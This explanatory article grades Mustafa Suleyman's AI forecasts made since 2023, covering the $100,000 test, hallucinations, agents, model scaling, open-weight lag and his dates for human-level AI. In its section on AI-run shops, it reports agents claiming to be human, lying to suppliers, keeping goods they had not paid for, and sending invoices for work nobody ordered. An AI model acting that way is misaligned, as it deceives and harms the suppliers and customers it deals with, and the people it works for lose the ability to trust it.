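# Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions since The Coming Wave and how they have turned out

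## Suleyman's career, his book and how his forecasts can be scored

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who co-founded two AI companies, DeepMind and Inflection AI, and now runs Microsoft's AI division. Since his book *The Coming Wave* came out in September 2023, he has publicly predicted what AI products would soon do, how fast the models behind them would grow, when they would match people at work and how dangerous they would become. Few of these forecasts have reached their dates. The clearest of those that have was that language models would largely stop presenting false statements as fact by 2025, and it was wrong. Most of the bigger forecasts either have dates still ahead of them or are hedged in ways that make them hard to score as right or wrong.

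### The posts he spoke from

Suleyman dropped out of Oxford, helped to set up the Muslim Youth Helpline and worked with London's mayor on human rights policy. He was also a negotiator for the United Nations and the Dutch government, according to Daniel (2024), in *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warns AI is a ‘fundamentally labor replacing’ tool*. In 2010 he, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind, a research lab with little to sell. Google bought it in 2014, and Suleyman ran its applied side. According to TeamDay's *Mustafa Suleyman*, a summary of a later interview, he called that decade "the flat part of the exponential", when the papers won praise but commercial uses were scarce. The summary also gives better control of data-centre air conditioning as an early justification for the $650 million purchase.

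In 2019 Suleyman moved from DeepMind to Google itself, where he was vice president of AI products and AI policy, according to Stanford HAI's *Mustafa Suleyman*. He had spent much of his decade at DeepMind trying to involve outsiders in decisions about the technology. The best-known attempt was a Google ethics board of independent members, who would have had no power to block anything. It collapsed within a week of its announcement after a dispute over one appointee. Suleyman told the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that two years of work had gone into the board.

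He left in 2022 to found Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Inflection raised over a billion dollars, began building one of the world's largest supercomputers, and offered a chatbot called Pi, short for "personal AI". Pi was meant to be warm and funny, to remember past conversations, and eventually to become something between a therapist and an executive assistant. Suleyman insisted in September 2023 that Inflection was not trying to build superintelligence and was not working on autonomous agents.

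Microsoft hired Suleyman in March 2024. On 19 March its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that Suleyman would lead Copilot, the company's AI assistant, along with its other consumer AI, and would report directly to Nadella (Sina, *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软*, 2026). By the end of 2025 Suleyman was promoting Copilot Actions, which types into a browser, clicks buttons and buys things on the user's behalf. Inflection had avoided this kind of product. Copilot Actions was not yet generally available, and Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that it "doesn't always get it right".

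Suleyman's job may have narrowed in 2026. In October, *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* (Millward, 2026) named Charles Lamanna and Jacob Andreou as the executive vice presidents with Copilot in their titles, which suggests that they had taken over running the product day to day. *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that in December 2026 Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI and expected models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest.

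These roles matter for judging Suleyman's forecasts because he knew about unreleased models and hardware orders that outsiders did not. He was also raising money or selling products for most of the period, and some of his forecasts, such as the size of Inflection's next model, were statements about his own company's plans. He has been fairly open about his commercial interests. When he argued in 2023 against releasing ever stronger models for anyone to download, he conceded that the argument suited a well-funded company like his, and called it "a bit of a total conflict of interest".

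### The argument of *The Coming Wave*

Suleyman wrote the book with Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher. They argue from history that useful technologies get cheaper and spread, often to people and purposes their inventors never had in mind, and that rulers who tried to keep one out usually only delayed it. Nuclear weapons are the partial exception, because they are expensive and hard to make, and have been the subject of decades of treaties. Suleyman and Bhaskar place AI and synthetic biology (the design and alteration of living things through their DNA) at the centre of the wave of technology now building, and neither has the features that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

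Their main worry is that a small group with a capable model or a cheap DNA synthesiser could do harm on a scale that once took an army or a government laboratory. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Suleyman compared this with social media, which gave ordinary people the reach of a 1990s newspaper without a publisher's accountability. He expected later AI models to spread the ability to get things done in the same way, giving "state-like powers" to small groups or even individuals.

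The Coming Wave argues that the technology will weaken states when people most need them. Citizens accept a state's authority in return for security and services, and cheap cyberattacks, engineered pathogens, disinformation and lost jobs all make these harder to provide. A frightened government might respond with total surveillance, which Suleyman and Bhaskar also regard as a disaster. They think giving up the technology would not work either, because societies need it to maintain living standards and deal with problems such as climate change.

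The Coming Wave defines containment as the ability to monitor a technology, limit it and if necessary stop it, by technical, legal and political means. Much of the book explains why containment looks close to impossible, given rivalry between countries, the profit motive and the openness of research. The last part insists that containment must be possible anyway and offers ten steps towards it. A reader can fairly object that "must" expresses a need and is not evidence that containment can be achieved, though the book does little to hide this tension.

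Very few of these predictions have dates. The warnings about weakened states and empowered small groups predict a trend but give no year or measure that could prove them wrong. The book's most checkable forecast concerns artificial capable intelligence (ACI), Suleyman's name for AI that can carry out complex goals in the real world with little human oversight. To test for it, he proposed the Modern Turing Test, which gives an AI a few months to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. He thought an AI could plausibly pass within two years.

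ACI is a stage before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at human level across a very wide range of tasks. People disagree about whether those tasks include physical work, and because robots lag behind chatbots, including it can make an AGI forecast years later. This is one reason to prefer forecasts about ACI, which can at least be checked against a sum of money.

### From a quotation to a grade

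Scoring a forecast takes five steps, and most disputes about Suleyman's record come from skipping one of the first four.

1. Fix the exact words. The $100,000 test circulates in several versions. When Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, described it as a business that the AI would run autonomously, Suleyman put back a qualifier, "with minor human oversight": a person would register the company and manage the bank account. In the version collected in Jessica Taylor's *2023 in AI predictions*, he called it "quite likely" that within five years an AI could do "the majority of those tasks" alone. The two versions differ in confidence, in date and in how much the AI has to do.

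2. Fix the due date, meaning the date by which the forecast, read in its own words, should have come true. The clock starts on the day he spoke. In February 2026 Suleyman gave white-collar work 12 to 18 months, which makes the claim due between February and August 2027. The press ran it again in May as if it were fresh, and a commentary from UTS (2026), the University of Technology Sydney, had to point out that 9 to 15 months were left. "By 2025" is ambiguous, and the generous reading runs to 31 December of that year. Some of his dates are soft on purpose. He explained in 2023 that by "10 years" he meant the medium term, as opposed to eight years or twelve.

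3. Fix the threshold, the observation that would settle the matter. A poor choice here can change the question. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But a headcount measures employment, and Hinton's sentence was about who reads scans better. Suleyman's claims about office work invite the same confusion between what AI can do and who still has a job.

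4. Weigh the hedge. "Will", "quite likely", "plausible" and "could" are different claims.

5. Find out what happened by the due date, and grade it. The grade is met, partly met or missed if the date has passed, and pending if it has not. A claim is untestable if its wording fixes no outcome to check. A later change of mind leaves the first forecast standing. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, judged in June that Suleyman had reversed the white-collar claim; the February words still fall due in 2027.

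Ignoring the fourth step does the most damage, as an invented example shows. Suppose a robot maker says in January 2030 that a machine able to fold a family's laundry *will* be on sale in two years. If none is on sale by January 2032, the forecast was wrong. If the robot maker had instead said that such a machine *could be as little as two years away*, its absence in January 2032, or even in 2040, would not contradict the forecast, because "as little as" gives an earliest date and no latest one.

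The "could" version is untestable, whether or not the machine appears in 2031, unless the speaker attaches a probability. If people gave the robot maker credit when the machine appeared but no blame when it didn't, the forecast could only improve the robot maker's record. Even with a probability, a single claim proves little, so forecasts need to be judged in batches. For example, someone who makes eight separate forecasts at 25% should see about two of them come true.

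### Who has kept score

Nobody seems to have scored Suleyman's forecasts as a whole. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), published in February, covers dozens of claims by AI leaders and commentators, including his DeepMind co-founders Hassabis and Legg, but none of his. It sensibly requires that a prediction be public, verifiable and attributable to a named person, with a stated or strongly implied deadline, but it applies these rules less strictly. Inhumain marks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrong for saying that AGI "could be" achieved by 2025, even though it notes that the language was equivocal. This is the same mistake as with the laundry robot. Inhumain also concludes that people who predict rapid AGI have consistently been wrong, but it bases this on three settled AGI claims, one by Altman and two nearly identical ones by Elon Musk.

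The AI Forecast Ledger states a rule for each claim more carefully, but in August 2026 it held only 12 forecasts, none by Suleyman. It had settled five, one as a hit and four as misses.

Taylor's yearly lists on the forum LessWrong include Suleyman. *2023 in AI predictions* lists the five-year version of the $100,000 test under December 2028, and *Mustafa Suleyman*, on the online AI forecast archive Boys Who Cried AI, also lists the test as open until 2028. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* adds his 2025 claim that AI able to act over "infinitely long time horizons" would basically exist by the end of 2026, which is a few weeks away.

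The other judgements each concern a single claim. The UTS and Okemwa pieces are both about white-collar work, and the journalism site Nieman Lab reported a bet over his forecast about false statements, which AI experts discussed on X. Some forecasters grade their own predictions, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They checked the numbers in their scenario of rapid AI progress one by one and found that actual progress was about 65% as fast as they had described, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. Suleyman's closest equivalent may be his admission, in the interview that TeamDay summarises, that he misjudged how open-source models would spread AI.

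AI forecasts in general have a mixed record. Taylor found that the forecasts about 2025 on the lists mostly predicted too much, and warned of a selection effect, since people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect striking things. Surveys, which also include less excited people, gave different results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were mostly close, with one clear error, an underestimate of 20 percentage points on the Cybench test.

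Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The public and the superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events, had expected far too little. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. In a December 2024 survey, for instance, the median date researchers gave for AI solving an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, but only slightly. Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

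That verdict covers company leaders as a group during a recent period of fast progress, so it is no substitute for grading what Suleyman said in 2023, but it does suggest roughly how much slack to allow. Multiplying the "two years" of September 2023 by one to three, following Todd's rule, puts the deadline for the $100,000 test between September 2025 and September 2029.

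## What he said AI would do by 2025

### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Suleyman described the Modern Turing Test to the press in June 2023, three months before *The Coming Wave* came out. He thought AI would pass it within two years, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*. A month later, he made a weaker claim in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), writing that something like this "could be as little as two years away".

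Fortune's version, in which AI would pass by June 2025, counts as missed, but Suleyman's own is untestable for the same reason as the hedged forecast about the laundry robot. He did give reasons for expecting fast progress. Programs such as AutoGPT could already chain a language model's tasks together, and developers were working on ways to connect models to banks and manufacturers. He thought AI mainly lacked a reliable memory and the ability to break a big goal into smaller ones without losing track of it.

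To pass, an AI would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person could approve various points, open the bank account and sign the papers, so Suleyman was not weakening the test when he mentioned "minor human oversight" to 80,000 Hours in September.

The phrase "make $1 million" is more of a problem, because it could mean sales or money in the bank. Suppose an AI spends $100,000 on stock, sells it all at 25% above cost and spends the proceeds on more stock. Ignoring other costs, after five rounds it has made about $1.03 million in sales but holds only about $305,000. It needs 11 rounds to hold $1 million. Suleyman has since confirmed the harder reading, replying "Exactly" when a host of the podcast Moonshots (2025) described the test as a tenfold return on investment. A small play-money prediction market,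 *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, used a slightly stricter test, and its traders put the chance at 15% in April 2025.

### What happened when AI ran shops

Nobody seems to have run the test as Suleyman proposed it, with $100,000 and several months. But several groups have tried smaller versions with AI agents, models that can take actions such as sending emails and placing orders.

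In early 2025 these agents had trouble running a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had models order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and some fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. Petersson found no clear link between these failures and the point at which a model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) filled up, so a lack of memory probably wasn't the cause.

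Anthropic had an AI agent run a real shop in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench. Willison quotes the agent's instructions in *Project Vend*, including a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic published these results in June 2025, near the end of the two years.

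The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, describes a newer model with better tools, including a web browser, a customer database and a stock list showing what each item had cost. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was a procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second AI, installed as chief executive, was less successful. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

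People still did much more than Suleyman's test allows, delivering the goods, stocking the shelves, checking every purchase and rescuing the agents from bad deals with customers. The AI chief executive's revenue target for one quarter was only $15,000. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, who had begun to tire of pushing for discounts. When Wall Street Journal reporters got their own machine, they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

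Models have since passed the tenfold mark, at least in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and one simulated year, with suppliers who overcharge, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top model in September 2026, finished with an average of $15,515, or 31 times its starting money. If it earned that evenly over the year, it would have passed ten times its starting money in under four months. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, came second with $14,428.

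But the $500 stake makes this result look more impressive than it is. A single vending machine has a limited number of customers, so an agent that started with $100,000 would probably still earn about $15,000, a return of 15%. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* also reports an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, well above the best score.

How the models made their money also matters, because in January 2026 Suleyman added a condition, asking whether an agent could "legally" turn $100,000 into $1 million (Agarwal, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, 2026). Some of the high scorers might not meet that condition outside a simulation. Andon Labs (2026) reports in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* that GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices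 it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old distributor's prices. However, GPT-6 Astra came first without ever lying.

Agents have done far worse with real money. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They made no sales, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. Most chose to spend the majority of the time idle. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 hit the limits on its outgoing email and switched to sending strangers invoices for work they hadn't ordered. It sent 50 invoices totaling $12,350 before Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled all the invoices.

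The closest thing so far to Suleyman's test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which finished in December 2026. Three of the strongest public models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help allowed. After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports totals of 12 sales, $826 in revenue and $2,742 in losses, excluding the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it spent so little, losing an average of $89 per business. It applied a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers.

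Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203 per business. All its customers came through Google ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same costs, its five businesses would have taken in about $1,640 and spent about $1,710. They would have nearly broken even, which fits Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close to running a profitable business, but they would still have been far from a tenfold return.

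| Test | Setting | Starting money | Time | Final money as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's target | Real web retail | $100,000 | A few months | 10 |
| Vending-Bench 2, best model | Simulated vending machine | $500 | One simulated year | 31 |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | Real businesses | $2,100 in total | 72 hours | 0.83 |
| Make Me a Million-Bench, 15 businesses | Real online businesses | $15,000 in total | 77 hours | 0.82 |

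The real-money tests were harsh in one way, because they gave a new business only three days to find customers. Longer trials with physical premises have had mixed results. Andon Labs put an agent called Mona in charge of a Stockholm café, and business was good in the first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). By September 2026, the company's AI-run store in San Francisco was losing money fast, according to a Slashdot headline.

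Suleyman has not set a firm new date. On Moonshots in December 2025, he said that "agents don't really work yet" but would become very good "in the next couple of years". One of the hosts took this to mean that agents would start to pass the test in 2027, then went straight on to ask about AI in science. Suleyman answered that question without confirming or disputing the year. He agreed to come back and celebrate once an AI had passed, so he evidently didn't think one had. Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, a newsletter article about an interview with him, nonetheless said that the test "is already being passed", a claim that the experiments with real money don't support.

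The five-year version of his prediction isn't due until 2028. It is easier to meet, because an AI could do most of the work of running a shop and still lose money. Claude Fable 5.2 arguably did much of that work in December 2026.

### Hallucinations "largely eliminated by 2025"

In June 2023 Suleyman posted on X that hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, would be "largely eliminated by 2025". He did not qualify this forecast with "could", which makes it much easier to hold him to.

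The prediction was bold at the time. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, was testing whether chatbots would repeat well-known false stories. ChatGPT and Google's Bard did so between 80% and 98% of the time, according to NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, in *AI gets accurate*. Crovitz was also an optimist, and predicted that in 2024 models would begin to stop making things up.

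Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher best known for his warnings about the technology, replied to Suleyman, "Bet?" Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, said he had already offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet and had not received a reply, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to double it. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive, asked for relevant papers.

Marcus later said that, in what he called the fine print, Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" to mean that a model could still be wrong 20% of the time. Marcus thought this far too lax for news, biography or medical information. The 20% figure comes from Marcus, who wanted to bet against the claim, not from Suleyman's post. Crovitz describes the bet only as proposed and doesn't mention anyone accepting it, so it seems that nobody agreed terms.

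Even with a threshold of 20%, they would have needed to agree on how to count. Suppose a model is asked 100 factual questions, gets 70 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer the other 20.

- As a share of all the questions, its error rate is 10%.
- As a share of the 80 questions it answered, its error rate is 12.5%.
- If a declined question counts as a failure, its failure rate is 30%.

The model meets Suleyman's reported threshold on the first two counts but not on the third. With a threshold of 5%, which might be closer to what most people mean by "largely eliminated", it fails on all three.

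Now suppose the same model guesses at the 20 questions it declined and gets five right. It now has 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. It knows more by the usual measure, but its error rate has risen from 10% to 25%, and it fails. Declining shouldn't count as a hallucination, because a hallucination is a false statement. But then a model that declined every question would have an error rate of 0%, so an error rate means little without the share of questions the model answered.

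Traders on *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, another play-money prediction market, argued about the same thing. One would rather have a system that was right 80% of the time, wrong 0.1% of the time and otherwise admitted that it didn't know than one that was right 99% of the time and wrong 1%. Another replied that a system which answered only 80% of questions would handle only trivial ones. The market's creator gave two rules that could conflict. A 95% reduction in hallucinations would be enough for a yes, but the answer was no as long as the creator could copy a prompt and get a hallucination. During 2025 the price implied an 8% chance of a yes.

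The choice of questions matters even more than the method of counting. NewsGuard tested models on known false stories in circulation, so its 80% to 98% range measures how they handle misinformation, not how often they are wrong in ordinary use. A model could pass the 20% threshold on questions about capital cities and fail it on obscure biographies. Suleyman's reported threshold came with no set of questions, so it isn't enough to determine whether his prediction came true.

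The public had only the words he posted to go on. If "by 2025" meant the start of that year, the prediction failed by Suleyman's own account. In his forecast for 2025, *Agents of action*, he called hallucinations "still a critical blocker for widespread adoption of AI".

The forecast missed even on the more generous reading, which gave him until 31 December 2025. Looking back on that year, Marcus wrote that GPT-5, OpenAI's big release of 2025, "didn't solve hallucinations" and that language models still weren't reliable. Marcus is not a neutral judge, since he had been on the other side of the proposed bet and was grading his own predictions at the time (he gave himself sixteen out of seventeen). But that December Suleyman himself told Moonshots that models had an "underlying hallucination/creativity sort of instinct", which he thought could be useful in science. This suggests that he didn't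 think the problem had been largely eliminated either.

He had already softened this prediction in *Agents of action*, where he no longer expected to eliminate hallucinations entirely but thought that within a year "we won't be fussing about them as much". He added that on most topics, asking an AI would be at least as reliable as using a search engine. This claim is more sensible, and the comparison with search is a good one because people need to know whether AI is better than what they would otherwise use. But he didn't say which topics he meant, or how to measure reliability when a search engine returns ten links for the reader to choose from, so the claim can't be tested as worded.

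### AI that sees and acts

In the same article, Suleyman made his main forecast about products for 2025, which was that AI would have "learned to see" and would "start to do things on your behalf". He used "see" to mean that an assistant could view and discuss the web page or program in front of the user, instead of relying only on what the user had typed into a chat window.

The part of Suleyman's prediction about seeing counts as met, but he deserves little credit for it because he was predicting that a product his own team had already built would catch on. He wrote that the capability "is now here", and that an AI able to work alongside people in their browser had been a major priority of his at Microsoft.

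Suleyman was more cautious about AI taking actions. He expected it to "start" doing so, and warned that genuinely useful agents faced "many formidable hurdles", such as connecting to large numbers of other systems. This modest prediction also came true in 2025. By December, as Suleyman told Moonshots, many software engineers were using agents to fix their code and write large amounts of it. The agent in Anthropic's shop was looking up prices in a web browser. Microsoft had Copilot Actions, though not yet on general release.

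Marcus concluded that "agents didn't turn out to be reliable" in 2025, and Suleyman said much the same when he remarked that they didn't really work yet. Neither assessment contradicts Suleyman's forecast, because he had promised a start, not reliability. Still, someone who read that "2025 is going to be a big year" and expected an assistant they could trust with a credit card would have been disappointed.

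*Agents of action* also lowered the bar for artificial capable intelligence (ACI). Suleyman had once tied ACI to the $100,000 test, but here he described it as the moment when AI "starts taking concrete actions on behalf of users", such as booking a restaurant table. By that definition, ACI arrived in 2025, roughly on the schedule he had suggested two years earlier. In January 2026 he returned to the $100,000 test, and by that standard ACI still hasn't arrived.

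## How fast models would grow and when they would match people at work

Suleyman based his product forecasts on the belief that the underlying models would keep growing very fast. He told Moonshots in December 2025 that the Modern Turing Test was based on computing power for the best models growing tenfold every year. In his September 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave figures for how large models would get, what they would cost and how far behind open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) would stay.

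| Forecast of September 2023 | Due date | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models 1,000 times larger within three years | September 2026 | Missed |
| Inflection's models 100 times larger than the 2023 frontier within 18 months | March 2025 | Missed |
| Open-weight models two to three years behind for at least five years | Every day until September 2028 | Missed |
| No $10 billion training run for at least five years | September 2028 | Pending, and looking good |

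### A thousand times larger

"Larger" could refer to a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, or to its training compute, the total calculations used in training. Compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so a thousandfold increase in compute might come from 32 times as many parameters and 32 times as much text.

Suleyman almost certainly meant compute. He described Inflection's plans in terms of "the compute that we have", and he noted in the same interview that developers could now match GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, with about 2 billion parameters. He expected this shrinking to continue for another three to five years.

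A thousandfold increase in three years is tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about half that fast, fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six times. At that rate, compute would grow 125 times in three years, or 64 to 216 times across the range. Models would take about 4.3 years to grow a thousandfold, so Suleyman's forecast would come true around the end of 2027.

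The largest known training run is even further behind. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model when Suleyman spoke, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, and that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, only 24 times as many. Epoch calls the Grok figure speculative. The largest run is probably bigger by now, because Epoch has no estimate for many newer models.

Even so, using a thousand times GPT-4's training compute looks out of reach. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equal to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each H100 performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a fairly typical rate for training, the whole site would need about 13 months for a run of that size.

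Suleyman still predicts growth on this scale. In December 2026 he said that training runs with 1,000 times the compute then in use were "baked into the system", according to Lichtenberg. He gave no date, so the claim is untestable, but growth of five times a year would reach that level in early 2031.

The forecast about Inflection's own models was further off, although he was in a much better position to know. He later told Moonshots that the company's cluster had about 15,000 H100s and was growing to 22,000. At the same rate per chip, training one model on all 22,000 for the full 18 months would have taken about 20 times the calculations that went into GPT-4. The interviewer, Wiblin, described the planned run as "10x or 100x larger" than GPT-4's, and only the lower figure was realistic with that hardware. Suleyman and his team left for Microsoft six months later, which explains why Inflection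 didn't finish the job but doesn't justify the factor of 100.

### The $10 billion training run

Suleyman was more cautious about training costs. He said people who expected a $10 billion training run had their maths wrong, because he couldn't see how anyone could spend that much in six months.

So far he is right. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did. These estimates count the hardware's cost only for the share of its life that a run takes up, not the full price of the chips.

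If the most expensive training run as of July 2026 cost $400 million, the record had grown tenfold since GPT-4, or about doubled every year. At that rate, a $10 billion run would come in early 2031. Under Epoch's longer-term trend, in which training costs grow 3.5 times a year, it would come in early 2029. Both dates are later than September 2028, though a small error in the Epoch projection could move its date before then.

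His reasoning has held up less well than his conclusion. Anthropic alone spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though that paid for much more than one training run.

Suleyman was talking about a single run, and the final run is a small part of what a model costs to develop. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs for the models it released. A total that includes all the experiments and failed attempts will reach $10 billion years before the cost of a single run does.

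Suleyman's forecasts about size and cost were also hard to reconcile. He estimated that each new generation of chips gave two to three times as much computing per dollar. If GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, a training run 1,000 times larger would cost about $16 billion after one new generation of chips and $6.4 billion after two. His size forecast therefore implied models costing around $10 billion by 2026, yet he ruled out a $10 billion run until at least 2028. The slower growth in spending is a large part of why the size forecast failed.

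### How far behind the open models are

Suleyman was "pretty confident" that open-source models would "consistently" stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least five years. That period runs until September 2028, but the forecast has already failed because the gap has not held.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It measures the lag by how much earlier closed models reached the same level on an index that combines scores from many tests. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months.

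Other methods give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. On cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months, and the British government's AI institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Even ten months is less than half the shortest gap Suleyman predicted.

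When Suleyman said on Moonshots that he "got that totally wrong", he meant that he hadn't expected the world's biggest companies to give away models that had cost them so much to train. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion with a team of 25, and then Meta released its Llama models, which let later startups such as Perplexity avoid most of that expense. He said the problem was "not really about performance, it's just cost". He also hadn't foreseen how cheap models would become to run. He estimated that the price per token (a word or piece of a word) had fallen about a hundredfold in two years.

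The surprise he described in 2025 came before he made the two-to-three-year forecast, which also shows that he wasn't retracting it. Llama 2 was already out when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, and he told Wiblin that its release was a good thing.

### His dates for human-level AI

Suleyman's dates for human-level AI seem to have come much closer since 2024, but he has also changed what the dates are for.

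| When he spoke | What AI would do | Calendar years | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Replace labour over the long term | None given | Untestable |
| December 2024 | Reach AGI in "two to five generations" of chips | About late 2027 to late 2034 | Pending |
| Late 2025 | Reach human level at most tasks, "likely" within five years | By about late 2030 | Pending |
| February 2026 | Fully automate most professional computer tasks in 12 to 18 months | February to August 2027 | Pending |
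| December 2026 | Exceed human level on "many, if not most" digital knowledge tasks | Likely 2027, certainly by 2028 | Pending |

The years listed for December 2024 assume that a generation of chips lasts 18 months to two years. Suleyman also said that AGI would not come on the GB200, then Nvidia's newest AI hardware. His definition of AGI at the time reportedly included physical work. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space. By Suleyman's 2024 definition it had not, because a model that operates a computer very well still can't do physical work such as repairing a boiler.

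The 2026 forecasts leave out physical work, so it would be wrong to say that his estimate for AGI fell from as late as 2034 to 2027. He could believe without contradiction that AI will do most desk work in 2027 but not most plumbing until the 2030s.

On Moonshots, Suleyman loosely defined superintelligence as AI that performs all tasks better than all humans combined and can keep improving itself. When the hosts pressed him for a date, he declined to give even an earliest or latest one.

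### What he said about office work

The February 2026 forecast is the best known of these, largely because of how the press reported it. Suleyman told the Financial Times that AI would reach "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks", and that within a year or 18 months it would fully automate most tasks that involve "sitting down at a computer". He named accounting, legal work, marketing and project management. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) reported his words accurately, but its headline referred to "all white-collar work".

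The headline exaggerated by turning most tasks into all work and by including things that white-collar workers do away from a computer, such as calming a client or inspecting a building. But Suleyman was partly to blame, because "most, if not all" is a very strong phrase, and he had told Moonshots only two months earlier that agents didn't really work yet.

In June he said that AI would automate mundane tasks and would not take white-collar jobs within 18 months. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, and Okemwa both treated this as a retreat. It partly was, because "mundane tasks" covers much less than "most, if not all professional tasks". His statement about jobs contradicted the headlines more than it contradicted his February quotations, which were about tasks.

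Lichtenberg called the December version "slightly roomier", pointing to its later dates and the move from "most" tasks to "many, if not most". It may matter more that Suleyman now predicted AI would *exceed human-level performance* on the tasks, whereas in February he had predicted it would *automate* them. Automation requires companies to hand the work over, but AI could exceed human performance in a laboratory without any office changing how it works.

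The "many" reading is also easy to satisfy, and AI has arguably done so already, so only the "most" reading is worth scoring. Because Suleyman said "certainly by '28," he would have very little excuse if the prediction were still unmet at the end of that year.

### The case that capability is close to his dates

The best evidence for Suleyman may be the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as making an animated advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional and decide whether a client would accept it. When Mazeika (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Import AI (2026),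 a newsletter, gave the figure as 16.1%.)

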